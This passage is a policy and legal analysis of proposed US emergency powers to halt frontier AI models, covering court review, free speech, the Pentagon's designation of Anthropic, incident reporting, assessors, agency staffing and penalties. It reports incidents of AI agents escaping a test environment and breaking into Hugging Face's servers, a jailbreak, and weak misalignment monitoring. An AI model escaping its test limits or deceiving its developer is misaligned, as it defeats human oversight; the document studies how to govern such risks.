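The exception for constitutional claims is also narrow, covering only claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution. A developer who says that the Secretary is punishing it for criticizing the President is challenging how the Secretary used the section, not the section itself. A court might read the exception broadly to avoid leaving such a claim without a remedy. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a fired CIA employee bring constitutional claims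 even though the statute left dismissals to the agency director's judgment. But the developer would spend the first weeks arguing about whether the court could hear the case.

The arguments against the bar are stronger, and Congress can reduce the risk of a hasty ruling in other ways. It could give the developer ten days to ask the district court in Washington to review a provisional order, require a ruling within five more days, and keep the order in force meanwhile. The judge would decide only whether adequate evidence supported the facts in the Secretary's written statement and whether those facts met the trigger, leaving the technical dispute for the full hearing.

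### How judges treat hasty or sweeping orders

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to new deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman of the federal court in New Orleans blocked the moratorium on 22 June.

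Feldman accepted that the spill was a disaster, but he objected that the department had not explained why a failure on one rig showed that every other rig was dangerous, or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet of water. He was also troubled that the summary of the report behind the moratorium implied that outside engineers had endorsed the halt, which several of them publicly denied.

Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and companies mostly kept their rigs idle until he did so on 12 July. The new order gave a longer explanation and was based on the type of drilling equipment instead of depth. He lifted it in October. The judge therefore did little for Hornbeck, but he made the department justify its decision. An official who stopped every frontier model because one had escaped from a test would face the same objection.

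Courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. They had done so for 40 years, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and required judges to decide for themselves what the law means. If a Secretary claimed that "loss-of-control scenario" covered any chatbot that broke a rule, a court would not have to defer to that reading.

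*Loper Bright* left two kinds of deference in place. Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, as the AI Kill Switch Act does for the companies and systems it covers. Courts would mainly check that Homeland Security had stayed within that power. Courts also defer to an agency's factual predictions in its own field, such as whether a model could break into a hospital network. A developer would therefore have a better chance of showing that an order exceeds the statute than that officials misjudged the danger.

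### Whether stopping a model restrains speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a restriction that blocks speech before publication. The system gave officials almost unlimited discretion and had no firm deadlines or prompt court review.

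*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000. *Bernstein*'s reasoning fits a model's weights poorly, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea, and the majority stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The answers a model gives are much more like speech, and users have a First Amendment interest in receiving them. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects those answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

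*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests that the government could usually defend an order even if a court accepted that it burdened speech. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech, then upheld it unanimously. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million American users, not about particular videos. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

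An order to stop an agent from breaking into hospital computer systems should pass that test, especially if it leaves the model's other uses alone. An official who stopped a model because of its political answers would almost certainly lose in court, because courts are far stricter with restrictions based on content. Restrictions on instructions for making a weapon fall between these two cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, although the ban depended on what the speaker said. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for information that people can already find elsewhere would help the government defend such restrictions, because it limits them to assistance that adds to the danger.

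An order that blocks publication of a model's weights most resembles the license Bernstein needed. If a court treated the order as a prior restraint, the government would need to offer quick review by a judge, but the FRONTIER Act rules out such review for provisional orders. The developer in *TikTok* had 270 days to comply with a law that Congress had debated for years, whereas a Secretary might issue an order overnight.

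### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts provides the best recent evidence on political misuse. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

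The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which let the Defense Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

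The government argued that commanders cannot depend on a supplier that builds its own limits into a product and might tighten them. It could point to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Judges also worried that nobody can fully inspect a model. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

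Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors. It argues that Hegseth used a law against sabotage to punish an American company for its public statements and negotiating position, without giving the company notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and both public directives on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo written after the announcements. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, but the company has no access to models it has delivered to the military, and the government later dropped that claim. Lin found that giving Anthropic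 a day's notice of the memo's contents could have exposed the mistake.

The evidence of retaliation was strong. The memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons for raising the risk level. The day after the designation, the official who wrote it told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The government also admitted it had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

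The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the section 4713 designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a military conflict (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

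Differences between the two statutes explain part of the split. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, and that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. It also rejected the free speech and due process claims.

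Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treated honest, open enforcement of contract restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Her reading is more persuasive, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. Almost all software companies also decide what their products will not do, and on the majority's reading the Pentagon could blacklist any of them after a failed negotiation.

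On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the ruling turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the section 4713 designation remains in force.

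*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government needed to win in only one court. Officials had two statutes they could use for the same purpose, so the company could prove retaliation in one court and still be excluded from military work under the order that another court upheld.

### Limiting officials to one route

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to Section 8. A developer could sue immediately over an action that broke this rule. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such exclusivity clause, so officials could still choose between it and export controls.

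Congress can bind the President in this way, since Jackson's opinion in the steel case puts a President who defies a statute in the weakest position. But an earlier exclusivity clause failed to constrain a President. A 1978 law made its procedures the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence, and after the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized wiretaps outside them. His lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorized military force. People who sued had trouble proving that the government had listened to them. An AI developer would know at once that officials had restricted its model, so the right to sue should work better here.

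The larger weakness is that the FRONTIER Act's clause depends on the official's reason for acting. The Pentagon said it distrusted a supplier, and the June letter was based on a risk of military-intelligence use. Officials did not claim an imminent catastrophe in either case, so the clause probably would not have stopped either action. To invoke it in June, Anthropic would have had to argue that officials actually believed its model was catastrophically dangerous. An official with a weak case could avoid the Act's safeguards by claiming a smaller danger.

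The clause could also block actions the government should be able to take. It covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model's use, which could include a Justice Department lawsuit or a search warrant. If a model were attacking hospitals and officials feared mass deaths, the developer could argue that the government had to use section 8 instead of going to a judge under the hacking law.

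A better clause would cover any restriction based on the danger of what a model can do or is doing, however officials describe it. It would exempt lawsuits, warrants, sanctions on named foreign persons and the government's choice of its own suppliers. The supplier exemption should cover only the government's own contracts, so that officials could not use it to cut a developer off from private customers.

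### Telling the public and Congress

The FRONTIER Act's publication duty leaves out provisional orders, so an 18-day order might never become public unless the developer announced it. For other orders, the Secretary can remove sensitive details but must explain the removal, and the bill sets no deadline for publication. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require the department to publish anything. Either bill could be amended to require the Secretary to publish the model's name, the restriction, its legal basis and its end date within two days. This information would not help an attacker much, because users would already have noticed the change in service.

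Congress would learn more under the FRONTIER Act than under the AI Kill Switch Act. Within three days of any order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must send four committees a copy, its basis, any technical assessment and, where relevant, the reasons for acting without notice to the developer. Within seven days of an order ending, the Secretary must report how it ended. The AI Kill Switch Act also requires a report but sets no deadline for it.

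The Pentagon case shows that notifying Congress achieves little if nobody checks the notice. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any alternatives, and the committees did not ask for more. The omission mattered only because Judge Lin treated it as a violation of the statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who sent an empty report on a provisional order would face no such ruling, because no court could review the order, which is another reason to allow early judicial review.

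Neither bill requires Congress to approve a renewal. Congress could make an order lapse unless a new law extends it. It cannot let one chamber cancel an order, because the Supreme Court struck down the one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A law ending an order would need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019, President Trump vetoed a congressional resolution to end the emergency he had declared at the southern border.

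Requiring Congress to approve an order would reverse that advantage, but 41 senators could then let a sound order expire by refusing to end debate. Members might also trade their votes for unrelated favors to or from the company. For an order against one developer, a judge's approval is a better check, because the judge must rule on the evidence and give reasons. Approval by Congress makes more sense when a restriction covers many developers or has lasted a year, because officials are then asking for a lasting policy.

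## Detecting danger, staffing the agency and enforcing orders

Judges and congressional committees can check an order only after an official issues it, and the official must first learn of the danger. In July the warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which went to law enforcement before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

### Incident reports

The AI Kill Switch Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a company to report a covered incident to Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The FRONTIER Act, in the text on Representative Trahan's website, gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the new Under Secretary for AI Security, once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic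 risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. But the police and the FBI cannot issue an order under the bill, and the Secretary of Commerce, who can, might not hear of the incident for another two days. The 24-hour warning should go to the Secretary as well.

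| Route | Who tells whom | Deadline | Effect in the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act report | Company to Homeland Security | 15 days after it becomes aware | Due 4 August, if the bill covered the incident at all |
| FRONTIER Act report | Developer to the Under Secretary | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Due 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement |
| FRONTIER Act warning | Developer to law enforcement | 24 hours after discovery | None, because no lives were at risk |
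| FRONTIER Act referral | Licensed assessor to the Secretary | 72 hours after it determines that a risk is imminent | None, unless an assessor was watching the test |
| Executive order of 2 June | Developer to the government, by choice | None | None for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release |

The first two dates assume that the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI was already stopping the runs by then. Reports on this timetable help officials investigate and spot patterns, but an attack that unfolds in hours would be over before the reports arrived.

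Nuclear plant operators have a much shorter deadline. They must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and the commission staffs its operations center day and night. An AI statute could require the same call for a few serious events, such as an agent working inside someone else's systems without permission, or a model that staff have tried and failed to stop. First calls will contain mistakes, so the company should be able to correct them without penalty.

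A short reporting deadline achieves little if the company has not noticed the problem, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were on Hugging Face's servers. The earlier alert on 27 June, about agents moving through OpenAI's own network, came soon enough for a report to be useful. If that was a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 30 June. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company that had decided its test could continue would probably not have used the term. The bill should define it to expressly include an agent that gets past the limits of its test environment.

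Victims are often the first to notice an incident. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report one confidentially, but the Under Secretary must review only developers' reports and "may" review the rest. The Under Secretary would therefore not have had to review Hugging Face's report. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA is separately finalizing an incident-reporting regulation. The 2022 law behind it will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours.

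Officials could make better use of a victim's report if the statute let them send its technical details to every large developer and required each to search its own logs and answer within hours. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers file the names of three contacts. Hugging Face went public about the incident on 16 July. Officials who called those contacts that day might have identified OpenAI's agents three or four days sooner.

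Employees can also report danger. A tip revealed that operators were sleeping on the job at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, even though the plant had resident inspectors. Staff at an AI company could report through the FRONTIER Act's public channel, but neither bill forbids their employer to punish them for doing so.

### Licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act would also make "very large" developers hire an independent organization, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. If that organization determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for consideration of an emergency order.

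This is the only provision in either bill that requires someone outside the company to raise the alarm. The assessor can see unredacted records, and its work covers models that the company uses only internally. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment after an incident. But the 72 hours run from the assessor's determination, so an assessor could take a month to reach one without missing a deadline. The bill requires a full report only every six months, and it gives assessors information on request, not real-time access to what agents are doing.

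The developer chooses and presumably pays its assessor, so the assessor has a reason to avoid losing a client. Commerce can revoke the license of an assessor whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, which gives assessors a reason to be strict. The bill also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which should make them more willing to take the work but removes one reason to be careful.

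Referrals would start late. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers need not hire an assessor until a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take clients. If Commerce used all 180 days, the duty to hire one would begin at least 18 months after enactment.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed an order on pre-release review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted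 partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

Early access could show officials that a model is unusually dangerous before its release, when restricting it is easiest. But the review tests only for hacking, so it would miss a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Developers can also decline to take part. The review ends when the model is released, and many dangers appear later or never involve a release.

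Both of this summer's episodes fell outside it. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic previewed its model for the government before release, but Commerce learned of the jailbreak from Amazon after launch. OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do in June, and a GPT-5.6 model took part in the Hugging Face break-in two weeks later. A review of the released product would not have caught that danger, because OpenAI had relaxed the model's refusals for an internal test.

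HSF Kramer also questions how voluntary the framework is when Commerce can follow up with export controls. It reports that in June Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a letter. Developers who fear such a letter have reason to cooperate, but also to show officials as little as possible.

### How much an outsider can tell

The best recent evidence on how much an outsider can learn about a developer's safety comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

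METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

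An official who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony, and the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce read the assessors' unredacted reports. But METR could not rule out misalignment even with extra material, so access alone would not let an agency promise that a model is safe. A trigger that required officials to prove misalignment would rarely be usable before an incident.

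### The Commerce Department's testing center

Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A loan from a government technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The think tank IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. Emergency orders would increase the amount it needs.

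The center has also lost its leaders. One director lasted only days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. ABC News reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

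Moving the testers closer to the President could speed up decisions and bring the testers more money. It would also make their findings less convincing as a check on a Secretary, because the same White House would supervise both. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force doesn't solve this problem because it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

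The center still has specialists in cybersecurity and biological security, and in May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A team that has already tested a model can judge a warning about it much faster than one that has never worked with the model.

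The FRONTIER Act would give the department far more to do. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the department would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days, as well as license assessors and review incident reports. The bill provides no money for this beyond fees that cover its register of developers. In July, Representative Obernolte proposed amending a separate bill to raise the center's funding to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody knew what the center would need, FedScoop reports. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

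### CISA

CISA is much larger, with 2,389 employees in January 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. It protects federal networks, advises infrastructure operators and is helping to build the classified test under the June order. As of a congressional hearing in November, it had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that those who left included members of its red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses. Their skills were the closest CISA had to what an AI emergency would require.

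The administration is now rebuilding CISA's staff. The agency has hired more than 200 people for critical roles and expects more than 400 others to join in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in June that CISA probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*.

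The 2027 budget request, by contrast, would eliminate 867 positions, including 120 of the 145 in the program that manages CISA's voluntary partnerships. MeriTalk puts the total cut at $386 million, while ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'* puts it at about $700 million. Losing partnership staff would weaken CISA's ties to infrastructure operators, which are the main reason to give the emergency power to Homeland Security.

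Neither department has enough qualified staff to use the power well today. The National Security Agency (NSA), which reportedly verified the June jailbreak, has technical skill, but neither bill gives it a formal role. Congress could let the Secretary borrow NSA analysts in an emergency, and it could fund a small permanent team inside the testing center. Even a team of 30 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $12 million a year, more than the center's whole appropriation.

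### Exercises

In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises in which a total of about 150 specialists from government and industry talked through imagined AI security incidents. The first was a four-hour session in June at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The second, in September at the AI company Scale's San Francisco offices, concerned an incident in financial services. The main finding was that companies and agencies needed a clearer way to share information, and in January 2025 CISA published a playbook that explains what to report voluntarily and to whom.

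Those exercises tested cooperation during an attack on or through an AI system, but not whether an official could order an unwilling company to stop a model or how long the company would take to comply. RAND's exercise on rogue agents came closer to testing this, and its participants struggled to establish who was responsible.

The power industry's GridEx exercise is a better model. Every two years NERC, the industry's reliability organization, runs GridEx, in which thousands of people at utilities and agencies respond to a simulated attack on the grid. Executives and officials have used it to discuss how grid emergency orders would work. A first AI drill could take a few hours and involve one agency, one developer and one hospital. An official would draft a real order for a test model, the developer would carry it out, and the hospital would switch to its backup, while someone timed each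 step.

### Checking that a company has obeyed

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company must confirm that it has carried out an order. Homeland Security must then verify this through an audit, automatic records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A company could delay this duty to verify by not sending its confirmation, though the department could still issue subpoenas. Inspectors might also need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need one if the owner refuses them entry, though an agency can get one without evidence of a particular violation.

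The FRONTIER Act has no comparable step and gives Commerce no inspection power of its own. The department can easily check that a public service has stopped by sending it requests, but this doesn't reveal whether researchers are still using the model internally or whether a training run has paused. The statute should let Commerce demand server logs and send an assessor to the site within a day.

### Fines, juries and prison

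The AI Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency-order section, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $10 million per violation per day. These fines would hurt most companies, but not necessarily the largest. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so its developer could pay $20 million a day and still keep some of the revenue.

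The AI Kill Switch Act also has a loophole for violations caused by a "technical defect", which do not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Congress probably meant to forgive paperwork errors. Read literally, though, the clause would also excuse a company whose off switch failed during an attack, provided it repaired the switch within 30 days of discovering the failure. The exception should not apply to emergency orders.

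The fines raise a constitutional problem because the Secretary imposes them. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", the kind of case that English courts of law once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own administrative judge, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to a jury. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that only courts of law could impose fines meant to punish, and that the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud.

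Homeland Security would rely on *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces because Congress had created new duties unknown to the common law. The Court distinguished that case in 2024 but did not overrule it. A duty to keep an off switch or obey an emergency order looks similarly new. The company would answer that the fine is meant to punish, since the bill tells the Secretary to consider the company's culpability and previous violations, and Roberts treated similar factors as signs of punishment. It would add that failing to control a dangerous product resembles negligence, which juries have always decided. The department has a respectable argument, but it could spend years defending its first fine.

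Suing in court avoids the problem because the company can have a jury. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Attorney General can seek the fine, in the federal district court in Washington. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury decides whether the company broke the law and the judge sets the amount. The AI Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security refer a case to the Attorney General for "appropriate relief" but does not specify whether that includes the fine, which one added sentence could settle.

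Jury trials do not slow the enforcement of emergency orders, because judges decide on injunctions without juries. The FRONTIER Act requires the judge to order compliance once the government shows that someone has violated an emergency order or is about to. The government does not have to prove irreparable harm. If the company still refused to comply, the judge could raise the daily contempt fine until it exceeded what the model earns.

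The FRONTIER Act also makes willful violations a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That could apply to an executive who tells engineers to keep a model running, and to an engineer who knowingly does so. Criminal penalties for individuals may deter more than a fine on the company, but they are hard to defend for violations of provisional orders. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the agency issues a final one, so a defendant might be unable to argue that the order was unlawful. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a similar limit on defendants in wartime price-control cases because they could have challenged the rule in another court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), it required some meaningful review before an agency's decision could support a conviction. Early court review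 of provisional orders would solve this problem.

### Signs that the power exists only on paper

Congress could pass either bill and still have no working power. Four things would show this before an emergency did.

- Nobody has held a drill. The agency should be able to produce a recent report that gives the time from first warning to signed order and from order to shutdown.
- Nobody is on duty. Commerce's June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the next emergency may start later than that. The FRONTIER Act makes companies name contacts, but does not require them to answer at night and does not require the government to name anyone.
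- No company has tested its shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the capability, but a written plan would not show that staff can stop a model whose agents are running on other companies' machines.
- The agency has published no methods. The testing center's silence matters here because the FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment only when the Secretary has published methods to apply.

Congress could require the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, to check all four every year and publish the results, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Congress could also withhold the power to issue final orders until the first methods are public, but allow provisional orders during an attack.
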